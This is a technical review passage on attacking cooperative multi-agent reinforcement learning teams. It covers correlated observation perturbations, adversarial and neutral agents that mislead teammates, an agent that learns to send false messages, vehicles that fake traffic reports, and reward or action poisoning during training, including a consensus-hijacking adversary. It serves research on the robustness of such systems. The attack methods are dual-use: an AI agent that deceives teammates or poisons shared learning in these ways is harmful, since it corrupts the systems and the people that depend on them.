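To get both, the attacker has to correlate the false observations. With $\hat{s}^A$ and $\hat{s}^B$ for what the two robots perceive, the team's policy under attack is

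$$\tilde{\pi}(a_A, a_B \mid s) = \sum_{\hat{s}^A, \hat{s}^B} \nu(\hat{s}^A, \hat{s}^B \mid s)\, \pi_A(a_A \mid \hat{s}^A)\, \pi_B(a_B \mid \hat{s}^B).$$

Each robot still draws its action independently given its observation, but the attacker can choose the two observations together. One coin toss per episode is enough. On heads, the attacker gives both robots an observation that leads them left, and on tails, one that leads them right. With a separate toss for each robot, the attacker would again be matching each robot's behavior separately.

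### When redirection works only some of the time

Suppose the attacker wants both robots at the right door and succeeds with each robot 80% of the time. How often both end up there depends on whether the failures coincide.

| | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| both right | 64% | 80% |
| different doors | 32% | 0% |
| both left | 4% | 20% |
| average reward | 6.8 | 10 |

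When the attack fails on each robot independently, the robots split up in almost a third of episodes. An operator who saw only the reward would think this was a reward-degradation attack. When the failures coincide, the attacker succeeds more often and the reward does not change. Each robot is redirected 80% of the time in both cases, so an experimenter who reported only that rate would miss the difference.

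Most real cases presumably lie in between. If $p$ is the success rate for each robot and $\rho$ the correlation between the two successes, the chance of a mismatch is

$$2p(1-p)(1-\rho),$$

which is 16% for $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Failures are more likely to coincide if the robots run copies of the same network and perceive nearly the same things.

Larger teams are much harder to steer if failures are independent. If an attack succeeds on each robot 80% of the time, five robots all comply 33% of the time and ten robots only 11%. To get all ten to comply 80% of the time, the attacker would need a success rate of 97.8% on each. Larger teams are easier to break up, however, and an attacker who redirects each of ten robots 20% of the time splits the group in 89% of episodes.

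### Reaching the target at the right moment

For each agent that has to change, the attacker needs a permitted false observation that produces that agent's part of the joint action, and all of these must be available at the same time. If the attacker can redirect robot A on 30% of steps and, independently, robot B on 30%, both can be redirected at once on only 9% of steps. An attacker who plans ahead might delay one robot until the other is in a suitable position, but this uses more of the budget.

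The agents the attacker leaves alone also react. Lee and colleagues, who designed the Wolfpack attack, point out that attacking one agent at a time lets its teammates learn to counteract the attack. In driving experiments by Zhu and colleagues, unattacked vehicles changed their actions more from step to step as the safety cost rose, which suggests that they were compensating.

Such reactions can also help the attacker. Suppose B waits to see which door A takes and then follows. An attacker who redirects A 80% of the time then gets both robots to the target door 80% of the time, with no mismatches and without touching B. In the original game, where both choose at once, nothing the attacker does to A can affect B's choice. The attack budget needed to steer a team therefore depends heavily on which agents respond to which others.

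### One agent that misleads the others

Adversarial Minority Influence, the attack by Li and colleagues, relies on this kind of influence, exerted by a single adversarial agent inside a trained team. While learning in simulation, this agent receives the reward

$$r^{\mathrm{AMI}}_t = r^{\alpha}_t + \lambda \sum_{i} d\big(\bar{p}_i,\, a^{\tau}_i\big).$$

The first term, $r^\alpha$, measures how badly the team is doing. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the adversary pushes each victim $i$ towards a target action $a^\tau_i$.

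Li and colleagues derive the second term from mutual information. For the adversary's action now and a victim's action one step later, given the state and the victims' current actions, it is

$$I(a^\alpha_t; a^\nu_{t+1,i} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t) = H(a^\nu_{t+1,i} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t) - H(a^\nu_{t+1,i} \mid s_t, a^\alpha_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy measures uncertainty about the victim's next action when the adversary's latest action is unknown, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains when it is known. A network trained on the victims' recorded actions estimates the probabilities.

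Li and colleagues keep the first entropy, which they call minority influence, and drop the second, which they call majority influence. Because only the adversary's policy can change, the easiest way for it to reduce the second entropy is to choose actions that fit what the victims are about to do anyway. This raises the mutual information without changing the victims' behaviour.

Mutual information can mislead an attacker. Suppose a robot enters an aisle only half the time if the adversary stops in front of it, and always enters otherwise. If the adversary always stops, the mutual information is zero, because an action that never varies carries no information. It is highest, at 0.32 bits, when the adversary stops 40% of the time, which makes the robot wait only 20% of the time. The entropy of the robot's action is highest, at 1 bit, when the adversary always stops and the robot waits half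 the time.

Maximising this entropy makes the victim's average behaviour as close to random as possible. Random behaviour is not necessarily the most harmful, so Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a target action. In the reward above, $\bar{p}_i$ is the victim's predicted action distribution, averaged over the adversary's possible actions. For discrete actions, the score $d$ is minus the sum of absolute differences between $\bar{p}_i$ and a distribution that puts all its probability on the target. The score is −1.4 if the victim chooses the target with probability 0.3, and rises to −0.8 if that probability is 0.6.

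A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", observes the full state and chooses a target action for every victim at each step. It learns by trial and error which targets increase $r^\alpha$, and the attacker needs it only during training. Its targets come to reflect what the adversary can achieve. In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the targets were fairly definite for two victims that the adversary influenced strongly and more spread out for one that it influenced less.

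The influence term sums a separate score for each victim, so it shares the weakness of separate matching. Two victims that each comply 80% of the time contribute the same amount whether or not they comply at the same time, and only $r^\alpha$ depends on the joint result. This matters little when the aim is to disrupt coordination. In the Marines battle, the oracle encouraged some victims to go north while others went straight east, so the team reached the enemy in two groups. It then encouraged them to shoot at different enemies. Getting all the victims to arrive together would be harder.

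### What Adversarial Minority Influence achieved

Li and colleagues compared their attack with four others on six StarCraft tasks and six locomotion tasks in which several agents control the joints of one simulated robot. Their attack did the most damage in 10 of the 12 tasks. Removing either the target actions or the one-way measure of influence weakened it in the tasks where they tested this. When they used ordinary mutual information as the bonus, the attack was often weaker than with no bonus, and it weakened further as they gave the bonus more weight.

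Another test of Adversarial Minority Influence used ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The adversary controlled one of them and earned more reward the farther apart the robots were. Over ten runs per method, the attack's average reward was 5.43 higher than the best competing attack's, and the difference from every competitor was statistically significant. Photographs of the final positions show that under the competing attacks, the adversary drove away while the other robots gathered as usual. Under Adversarial Minority Influence, one victim joined the adversary, but most of the swarm still gathered.

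All these experiments aimed for the team's worst outcome rather than a behaviour of the attacker's choosing. Li and colleagues rewarded the adversary for losses in StarCraft, for low speed in locomotion and for distance between the gathering robots. The formula also allows a reward for bringing all the robots to a particular corner, but they did not test this.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that victims might fail simply because they have lost a teammate. In their experiments, making one team member act randomly sharply raised the failure rate. The objection applies to the total damage, which includes the loss of a useful member, but it does not explain why Adversarial Minority Influence did more damage than competing attacks, which also took over one agent.

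### Several attackers who share what they see

Several adversarial agents working together might mislead their teammates more effectively than one could alone. *CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied StarCraft teams with two, three or four malicious members. The other members had been trained with MAPPO and were no longer learning. The attack again aimed to lower the team's performance.

At each step, a Transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another, combines the malicious agents' observations into a shared summary. Each attacker chooses its action from this summary and its own observation. For comparison, Niu and colleagues extended five earlier attacks, including Adversarial Minority Influence, to several attackers that each used only their own observations. Each cell below gives the reward of the best of these five attacks, then the reward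 of the attack with shared observations. Higher values mean more damage to the team.

| Battle | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed units, 10 against 9 | 16.39 / 17.31 | 18.28 / 18.70 | 18.24 / 19.41 |
| mixed units, 9 against 9 | 16.02 / 17.05 | 17.43 / 18.17 | 18.59 / 18.87 |
| Marines, 8 against 8 | 13.29 / 13.68 | 15.49 / 15.58 | 16.86 / 17.07 |
| Marines with support, 10 against 10 | 15.51 / 15.66 | 17.75 / 18.01 | 19.14 / 19.16 |

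Sharing observations helped in all twelve cases, but the gains were only 0.07% to 6.47%. Going from two to three attackers increased the reward by 7% to 15%, so the number of agents the attacker controlled mattered more than whether they shared observations. Part of that increase must come from the team having one fewer agent working for it.

Niu and colleagues also prove that sharing observations cannot weaken the best possible attack, since an attacker can always ignore the extra information. The proof does not guarantee that training will find a better attack. In a separate comparison, averaging the observations worked better than not sharing them, but not as well as combining them with the Transformer.

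Attackers who act separately might also get in each other's way. Niu and colleagues suggest this because, in the first battle, the reward of Adversarial Minority Influence fell from 18.28 with three attackers to 17.64 with four. This is weak evidence of a general problem, because the drop is only slightly larger than the standard deviation with four attackers (0.56), and adding an attacker increased the reward of the separate attacks in every other case.

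Sharing observations could help attackers more when they want to steer the team toward a particular behavior than when they only want to lower its reward. It gives them a common signal, which they would need to make their victims succeed and fail at the same time. Niu and colleagues measured only damage, so their results do not show how large this benefit would be.

### Influence from neutral third parties

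Peng and colleagues consider attacks by neutral agents, which are neither allies nor opponents of the victims and can affect them only through the shared environment. An example would be a car that drives on the same road as two competing fleets but belongs to neither.

The aim is to make the victims fail at their task. Since the attacker does not know the victims' reward, Peng and colleagues build a substitute from "failure paths", the ways in which the task can go wrong. The reward of adversary $i$ is a weighted sum over these paths:

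$$R^i_\alpha = \sum_j W_j R^i_j.$$

The neutral agents earn reward for damaging the victims and delaying their task. Each neutral agent sees only part of the environment, so it cannot calculate this reward exactly at every step. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, estimates it instead. The attacker trains the network so that its estimates over an episode add up to a score based on the final result, which the attacker observes.

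| Task | Victims | Win rate, no attack | Win rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine against Marine | one agent | 100% | 4% |
| Colossus against 30 Zerglings | one agent | 100% | 10% |
| Marines, 8 against 8 | team | 95% | 8% |
| Marines with support, 10 against 10 | team | 96% | 0% |
| motorway driving | team of three | 100% | 12% |
| driving through a junction | one agent | 72% | 28% |

The neutral agents do not replace any of the victims, so the damage to the three teams cannot come from losing a teammate. The extra agents might still get in the way just by being present. Peng and colleagues also trained neutral agents with a more traditional reward, keeping everything else the same. These agents lowered the win rate in the battle of eight Marines by about 20%, compared with 80% for the agents trained with the estimated reward. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the neutral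 agents learned to do.

The weights $W_j$ could give an attacker some control over how the team fails. For example, an attacker who gave weight to delay but not to damage might slow a fleet of vehicles without causing crashes. That would be closer to steering, but the only reported results are win rates, which do not show whether a team was delayed or destroyed.

### Whether anyone has steered a deployed team

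Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which an attacker steered a trained, deployed team to a behaviour the attacker had freely chosen. The searches did not cover other kinds of publication, so one may exist. Recent attacks are still mostly designed to lower reward. For example, the attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by altering the observations of one Stalker in a five-unit StarCraft team.

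The closest direct evidence comes from an older paper, *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020). It trained teams that exchanged learned messages, then replaced one member with a self-interested agent. The other members' policies stayed fixed while the new agent learned to maximise its own reward, partly by choosing what to tell them. Its training used gradients through the teammates' networks, so an attacker would need white-box access to those networks to train such an agent.

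In two of the tasks, six agents had to cover the free cells of a grid, either all of them or only those in its right half. An agent earned a reward for each cell it reached before any other agent. In the third task, sixteen agents had to reach separate goals without any two occupying the same cell. The table gives the average return per agent, with and without messages from the self-interested agent.

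| Task | Original team | Self-interested agent, silent | Self-interested agent, with messages | Teammates, silent | Teammates, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole grid | 67.1 | 45.5 | 103.7 | 58.6 | 45.6 |
| right half | 52.9 | 27.6 | 90.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 |
| separate goals | 29.1 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 28.0 | 8.9 |

When Blumenkamp and Prorok decoded the messages, they found that the self-interested agent was sending false information about which cells it had covered, while its teammates' messages were accurate. The false messages misled its teammates about what the team had covered.

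In the covering tasks, the messages mainly transferred reward from the teammates to the self-interested agent. For the whole grid, the returns of all six agents added up to about 332 with its messages and 339 without them. For the right half, the total was about 265 in both cases. This looks different from a reward-degradation attack, which would try to reduce the total. In the task with separate goals, the side effects were much worse. The self-interested agent gained about 20, while its fifteen teammates lost about 287 in total.

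The experiment shows that one agent can mislead teammates whose policies are fixed, and can do so for a purpose other than damaging the team. Blumenkamp and Prorok specified only what the self-interested agent should gain, not what its teammates should do, so the experiment does not show that an agent can steer the team into any chosen behavior. When the teammates could train again alongside the agent, their returns recovered to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1, and the agent's fell to 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6.

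Self-interest also motivates the attack by Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*. In their simulation, trained agents control the traffic signals at a network of junctions and rely on nearby vehicles to report their presence. A small group of vehicles learns to send false reports, in which each pretends to be several vehicles, so that the signals favour it. The group does not need to know the signals' policies. Its reward is

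$$r_t = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\big(w^i_t - w^i_{t-\tau}\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of colluding vehicles on the road, $w^i_t$ is vehicle $i$'s accumulated waiting time, and $\tau$ is the interval between decisions.

Qu and colleagues report that the colluding vehicles significantly reduced their total travel time, but that the benefit was smaller for larger groups. This is likely because colluding vehicles on crossing roads need green lights at the same time. As in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the attackers chose the benefit they wanted but did not specify how the victims should behave.

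Attacks that have a chosen effect on the victims themselves are easier to find in groups that follow a fixed rule. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) studies robots that spread out to watch over an area. Each robot covers the points closer to it than to any other robot, moves towards the centre of that region, and repeats. If a hostile robot drives to a place it wants to control, the rule sends the other robots away from that place.

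For example, in a corridor one metre long, two normal robots would settle at 25 cm and 75 cm and watch half the corridor each. If a hostile robot stays at 50 cm, a normal robot to its left will settle at about 17 cm, leaving the hostile robot in charge of two thirds of the corridor. Here the attacker does choose which places the other robots stay away from. However, the robots follow a rule instead of learning their behaviour. The rule guarantees that they will react this way, whereas a trained policy might not.

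*Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the reverse arrangement, in which a group of defenders learns to surround and herd an attacking swarm. In one simulation, the defenders guided a surrounded swarm towards a second one and then treated the two as a single group. They controlled where the swarm went, but the swarm moved in one of a few organised attack patterns, so the result is weak evidence about misleading a team that has learned to cooperate.

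The most flexible steering again involves a single robot. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a human operator directs a robot live by switching between image patches inserted into its camera stream. The attacker uses white-box access to prepare the patches beforehand, each designed to produce a particular kind of movement. The operator can then combine them without specifying a complete target policy in advance. The method worked in simulation and on physical robots, on tasks including object handling, aerial delivery and driving. To use it on a team, an operator would have to switch several robots' patches together and handle the mismatch whenever one robot failed to respond.

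Nobody seems to have tried this with a team, perhaps partly because suitable tests are lacking. The usual team benchmarks, such as StarCraft and the warehouse, measure how well a team does one thing and have nothing like Meta-World's opposite tasks. An experimenter would first have to define another joint behaviour, such as all the robots gathering in one corner, and then count the episodes in which every robot did it.

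## Steering a team by interfering with its training

A deployed team is hard to steer partly because its members have already learned to coordinate on something else. If the attacker interferes during training, the agents can learn to coordinate on the attacker's joint policy, much as they would on a good one. Theory on these attacks is well ahead of theory on steering deployed teams. Most of it concerns small games in which researchers can work out exactly what each agent will learn, and two papers from 2023 remain central. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which is about corrupting human feedback, still cites them as its examples of poisoning in multi-agent learning.

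The attacker needs access to the training process, which Andam and colleagues point out is not always feasible. An attacker might edit recorded data, intercept data passing between the agents and their simulator, join the training as a participant, or train an agent for someone else.

### What learning agents settle on

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so theorists usually ask which joint policies are stable. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In the two-door game, two robots earn 10 for choosing the same door and nothing otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are Nash equilibria, because a robot that switches alone loses the 10. A *dominant strategy* is best for an agent whatever the others do. Neither robot has one, because the best door for each depends on which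 door the other chooses.

An attacker who wants both robots at the right door therefore has to make going right dominant for each robot or remove every other equilibrium. Making that outcome an equilibrium is not enough, because it already is one and the robots still learned to go left.

### Editing recorded rewards

Suppose the robots learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without trying anything themselves. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who edits the rewards in such records before the agents see them. The attacker picks a target action for every agent in every situation and looks for the smallest total edit that makes each target action dominant. If there is only one situation and one step, the problem is

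$$\min_{r^\dagger} \sum_{k}\sum_{i} \big|r_i^{(k)} - r_i^{\dagger,(k)}\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) \ge R_i^\dagger(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota$$

for every agent $i$, every other action $a_i$ it could take, and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. Here $k$ numbers the records, $R_i^\dagger$ is agent $i$'s average edited reward for a joint action, and $\iota$ is a small positive margin.

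In the two-door game, suppose the records contain each combination of doors once and the attacker wants a margin of 1. If B goes right, A already prefers the right door by 10. If B goes left, A earns 10 by going left and 0 by going right, so the attacker has to shift the difference between these two rewards from −10 to +1, a change of 11. The same is true for B. Changing a single outcome is enough:

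| Door of A | Door of B | Recorded reward of each robot | Edited reward of each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 10 | −1 |
| left | right | 0 | 0 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 10 | 10 |

After the edit, going right earns a robot 10 more than going left if the other robot goes right, and 1 more if the other goes left. The edit changes each robot's recorded rewards by a total of 11, or 22 for both, and no smaller change would work. If the records contained each combination 100 times, the attacker would have to shift an average over 100 entries, which would take a total change of 2,200.

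The attacker could halve these changes by editing only A's rewards. Right would then be dominant for A, and B would do best to follow. But B would have to predict A's action without seeing A's rewards, because each agent in this setting sees everyone's recorded actions but only its own rewards. When every agent has a dominant action, none of them needs to predict the others. Wu and colleagues therefore need to assume only that the agents will learn to play a dominant-strategy equilibrium if the data contain one.

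Attacking each agent separately would waste effort. In one example, two agents choose between actions 1 and 2. If its partner picks action 1, an agent earns 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. If its partner picks action 2, the agent earns 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Action 1 is dominant, meaning it earns more whatever the partner does, so an attacker who wants both agents to choose it can leave the data alone. An attack designed for single agents ignores the partner's action and uses only the agent's own rewards, which were 3 or 1 for action 1 and 2 or 0 for action 2. If the records mostly show the agents choosing different actions, action 2 looks better on average, and the attacker changes the data unnecessarily.

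### Working backwards through time

In a task with several steps, an agent also cares about what its action leads to. Its value for a joint action at step $h$ is

$$Q_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}) = R_{i,h}(s, \mathbf{a}) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})\, V_{i,h+1}(s'),$$

where $V_{i,h+1}(s')$ is what the agent will earn from the next step onwards if everyone follows the target policy. The attacker starts from the last step, where there is no future to consider, and then works back to the first, requiring at each step that the target action have the highest $Q$ by the margin $\iota$.

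Suppose A's target action at the first step leads to a state worth 4 and its alternative leads to one worth 7. The target action's immediate reward must then exceed the alternative's by 3 plus the margin. The attacker could also narrow the gap between 4 and 7 by editing later rewards. Wu and colleagues show that the attacker can find the smallest total change to the rewards over all steps by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

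Careful learners know that averages from limited data are unreliable. The attacker allows for this by keeping the lowest plausible value of the target action above the highest plausible value of every other action. This is possible if

$$\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\rho,$$

where rewards lie between $-b$ and $b$, $H$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is the uncertainty in each average reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, ten steps and a margin of 0.1, the uncertainty can be up to about 0.17. Longer tasks need more data because uncertainty about later steps accumulates.

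The attack also requires *full coverage*, meaning that the records must contain every joint action for every state and step. If one is missing, the attack will fail against some learners, however the attacker changes the remaining rewards. For the four warehouse robots, the records would need all 625 joint actions in every state, which few real data sets would contain.

Larger teams can also cost much more to poison. Wu and colleagues construct data sets for which the cost is at least proportional to $nA^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $A$ is the number of actions each has. With five actions per robot, this expression is 10 for two robots and 500 for four. The cost grows this way because a dominant action has to be best against every combination of the others' actions, including combinations the team would never choose.

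These results allow each agent to have its own reward, whereas the agents in a cooperative team share one. This makes no difference in the two-door example, because the edited rewards are the same for both robots. With a shared reward, the attacker can always make the target dominant by increasing the reward with each additional robot that follows the target, but the increases must together fit within the permitted range. The largest possible margin is therefore $2b/n$ instead of $2b$. For ten robots with rewards between −1 and 1, it is 0.2 instead of 2.

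### Faking a unique equilibrium

It is enough for an attacker to make the target the only Nash equilibrium in the edited data, which is a weaker condition than dominance. Agents that look for an equilibrium can then find only the target. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) uses this condition for two opponents in a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Uniqueness matters because agents that find two equilibria may choose between them arbitrarily, and so may not play the target.

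Let $R$ be player 1's reward, which player 2 tries to minimise. The attacker needs

$$R(a_1, \pi_2^\dagger) < R(\pi_1^\dagger, \pi_2^\dagger) < R(\pi_1^\dagger, a_2)$$

for all other actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, so that a player who leaves the target alone does strictly worse. In a zero-sum game, such a strict equilibrium is always the only one. The reason is that players in these games can mix and match equilibria: if $(x, y)$ were a second equilibrium, then $x$ would also do as well as $\pi_1^\dagger$ against $\pi_2^\dagger$, and the inequality rules that out. The two-door game is not zero-sum, and the argument fails there. Both doors are strict equilibria, and a robot that plays its part of one against a partner playing the other ends up at the wrong door.

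In the paper's example, the attacker wants both players in rock-paper-scissors to choose rock. The table gives player 1's reward for the five outcomes in the data, before and after the attack.

| Player 1 | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 → 0.01 | 1 |
| paper | 1 → −0.01 | no data | no data |
| scissors | −1 | no data | no data |

The edited data make paper lose narrowly to rock, so neither player has a reason to choose anything but rock if the other plays rock. The attack changes the rewards by a total of 2.02, compared with 4 for a simpler attack that moves every relevant reward to its limit. It needs no data on what happens when both players avoid rock. The dominant-strategy attack would be impossible without that data.

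The new attack's advantage on complete data is less clear. Wu and colleagues tested a version of matching pennies in which player 1's reward is random, but positive when the coins match and negative otherwise. They wanted both players to choose heads. With 100 records per outcome, the new attack changed the rewards by a total of 99.47 on average, and the dominant-strategy attack by 198.38. But player 1's average reward is 0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch, and raising just one of the mismatches to slightly above 0.5 would make heads dominant for both players. The dominant-strategy attack treats the players' rewards as separate, so it probably counts the same change twice.

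Both offline attacks install targets in which no agent chooses its action at random. Wu and colleagues explain that it is generally impossible to fake a unique equilibrium in which agents do choose at random, because tiny differences in the estimated rewards change the probabilities of their actions.

### Changing only actions, or only rewards

In *online* learning, the agents gather experience during training. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) places an attacker between the agents and the environment. The attacker sees all states, actions and rewards, and can change an agent's action before it reaches the environment or a reward before it reaches the agent. The *loss* counts how often agents depart from the target policy, and the *cost* adds up all the changes the attacker makes. An attack is successful and efficient if both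 grow more slowly than the length of training, so that in a long run the agents almost always follow the target policy and the attacker rarely intervenes.

An attacker who changes only actions cannot always achieve this. In Liu and Lai's example, two agents repeatedly play a one-step game in which both receive the same reward:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1 | 0.5 |
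| **A defects** | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attacker wants both agents to defect. Replacing actions changes which of these rewards the agents receive, but it cannot create a reward below 0.1 or above 1. If the attacker does not replace their actions when both defect, they receive 0.1. This is already the lowest possible reward, so the attacker cannot make any other joint action strictly worse than mutual defection.

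The agents also find equilibria only approximately, so in every other outcome some agent must gain more than a margin $\varepsilon$ by switching its action. Under mutual cooperation, one agent, say A, must therefore gain more than $\varepsilon$ by defecting. Once A defects and B cooperates, A would lose by switching back, so B must gain more than $\varepsilon$ by defecting too. B gets $0.1$ if it keeps cooperating, so mutual defection must give it more than $0.1 + \varepsilon$.

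The only way to raise its reward is to replace defections with cooperation. If the attacker turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation with probability $q$, the agents receive $0.1 + 0.9q$ on average. For a margin of 0.09, $q$ must exceed 0.1, so the attacker has to intervene in more than one round in ten throughout training, even though the agents are doing what the attacker wants. The number of interventions therefore grows in proportion to the length of training.

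Mutual defection is the worst outcome in the game, but changing actions can work if the attacker's target is better for every agent than some other outcome. Suppose the attacker wants A to cooperate and B to defect, which gives a reward of 0.5. Liu and Lai's method does not change the agents' actions when both comply. If only one complies, it substitutes the target outcome with probability 0.75 and mutual defection, which gives 0.1, with probability 0.25. The expected reward is then $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.4$. If neither complies, the probabilities are 0.5 each and the expected reward is 0.3. Each agent therefore gains 0.1 by complying, whatever the other does. The attacker has steered them away from mutual cooperation, which would have given 1, and interferes less as they learn.

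Attacks that change only rewards are limited in a different way. Liu and Lai require the changed rewards to stay within the original range of 0 to 1, so the attacker cannot deter departures with huge penalties. In their second example, mutual defection at the first step gives a reward of 0.2 and usually leads to a state where mutual defection gives 0.1. Any other first step usually leads to a state where it gives 0.9. If the agents defect at the second step, their expected reward there is 0.18 after mutual defection at the first step and 0.82 after anything else. Even if the attacker cuts the immediate reward for a departure to 0, mutual defection needs an immediate reward of at least 0.64 to match the departure's total. The attacker would therefore have to add at least 0.44 to its reward in every episode. Liu and Lai show that changing the second-step rewards too does not remove the problem.

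Attacks that change rewards also have limits against a single agent. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises the environments in which they work, and compares a vulnerable version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a robust one. One of the target policies made the robot run backwards, and the experimenters obtained it by training on a modified reward.

### Changing both

Changing both actions and rewards removes both problems. In Liu and Lai's *mixed attack*, the attacker leaves an agent alone if it chooses its target action. Otherwise, the attacker replaces the agent's action with the target action and sets the agent's reward to 0. The environment always develops as if every agent had chosen its target action, so an agent that chooses a different one loses its immediate reward without improving its future rewards.

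In the cooperate/defect game, defecting now pays 0.1 and cooperating pays 0, whatever the other agent does. An agent that cooperates 1,000 times has therefore earned 100 less than it could have. This shortfall is its *regret*, and many learning algorithms come with a guarantee that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. If an agent's regret is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$, it can have cooperated at most $\mathcal{R}(T)/0.1$ times. For $m$ agents, Liu and Lai prove

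$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le \frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest average reward that any agent earns by following the target. It must be above zero, or a reward of 0 would be no punishment. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the two agents depart from the target at most 20,000 times in a million rounds, or 1% of their decisions. Over a hundred million rounds, the limit falls to 0.1%. The better the agents are at learning, the more cheaply the attacker can steer them.

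This attacker needs to know the target policy but not the environment or the learning algorithm. Liu and Lai call this "gray-box" access. Their "white-box" attacker knows the environment completely, while their "black-box" attacker does not even know the target policy and has only a reward of its own to maximise. All three can watch and override everything that passes between the agents and the environment, so even the black-box attacker has far more power than a reader might expect from the name.

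To find the joint policy that best serves its purpose, the black-box attacker first takes over all the agents' actions for a number of episodes and gives every agent a constant reward of 1. It then runs the mixed attack with the policy it has found. For a learning algorithm called V-learning, Liu and Lai prove that both loss and cost grow no faster than $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes if the takeover also lasts $K^{2/3}$ episodes. With ten million episodes, the takeover would last about 46,000, or less than half a percent of the total.

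Simulations with ten million episodes agreed with the theory. When the target was mutual defection in the two-step game, the total amount of tampering grew in proportion to the length of training for attacks that changed only actions or only rewards, but levelled off for the mixed attack. In another test, three robots collected empty cans and decided when to save their batteries. The attacker tried either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the rewards of the other two. With both goals, the black-box attack did almost as well as the attack in which the target policy was known.

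These problems were tiny (the robots' task has eight states), and the guarantees do not extend to neural networks such as those that MAPPO trains. The attacker also has to keep interfering until training ends. If the agents kept learning afterwards, the true rewards would give them an incentive to change back.

### One participant that ignores its neighbours

Both kinds of attacker above stand outside the team and can alter every agent's rewards. In a team that trains without a central computer, one member may be enough. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study agents that each see the whole situation but only their own reward, and that want to maximise the average of everyone's rewards. Each agent trains its own critic and its own estimate of the team's reward. It sends the parameters of both to its neighbours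 and then averages what it has received with its own:

$$v^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c_t(i,j)\, \tilde{v}^j_t .$$

Here $\tilde{v}^j_t$ contains agent $j$'s critic parameters after its latest update, and the weights $c_t(i,j)$ add up to 1 for each agent $i$. Normally this *consensus* step spreads information about every agent's rewards through the network without any agent revealing its own. The adversary updates its critic from its own reward and sends out the result like the other agents, but skips the averaging.

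In a simplified case, the agents estimate a single number, which should be 0 according to an honest agent's rewards and 10 according to the adversary's. The honest agent moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards 0, averages it equally with the adversary's 10, and repeats. Its estimate settles at $10/(1+\alpha)$, which is about 9.1 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 9.9 for $\alpha = 0.01$. The algorithm gradually reduces $\alpha$ to zero so that learning can converge, but it keeps averaging the estimates equally, so the honest agent's own experience eventually stops affecting its estimate.

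Figura and colleagues prove this for whole networks. Their first theorem holds the agents' policies fixed and shows that, with probability 1, every agent's critic converges to the same parameters $v_\theta$, the unique solution of

$$\Phi^\top D_\theta \big(\hat{R}^{j}_\theta + \gamma P_\theta \Phi v_\theta - \Phi v_\theta\big) = 0,$$

where $j$ is the adversary. The matrix $\Phi$ describes each state by a list of features, $D_\theta$ weights states by how often they occur, and $P_\theta$ contains the probabilities of moving between them. The equation requires the value of each state to match the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows, as nearly as the features allow. The only reward in it is the adversary's. Everyone's estimate of the team's reward converges to an estimate of the adversary's reward in the same way.

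In the second theorem, the policies learn too, but more slowly than the critics. They converge to a point where small changes to them no longer improve the return estimated by the critics. All the agents therefore maximise the adversary's objective, at least locally and within the accuracy of the critics, even though their training is meant to maximise the team's reward.

The proof assumes exactly one adversary with a well-defined objective. The critics must be linear in their features, and all agents must use the same features. Rewards must be bounded, and the communication network must be connected on average, though individual links need not always be active. The agents' policies must keep giving every action some probability. The theorem does not apply to centralised training, where one algorithm sees the rewards and there is no averaging step for an adversary to skip.

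The adversary may use any bounded reward, including an invented one, which is about as close as the theory comes to letting one member choose what the whole team does. For example, if the adversary used a reward for gathering all the robots in one corner, then according to the theorem the others would learn to gather there, as long as the critics can represent this goal and learning does not stop at a poor local optimum.

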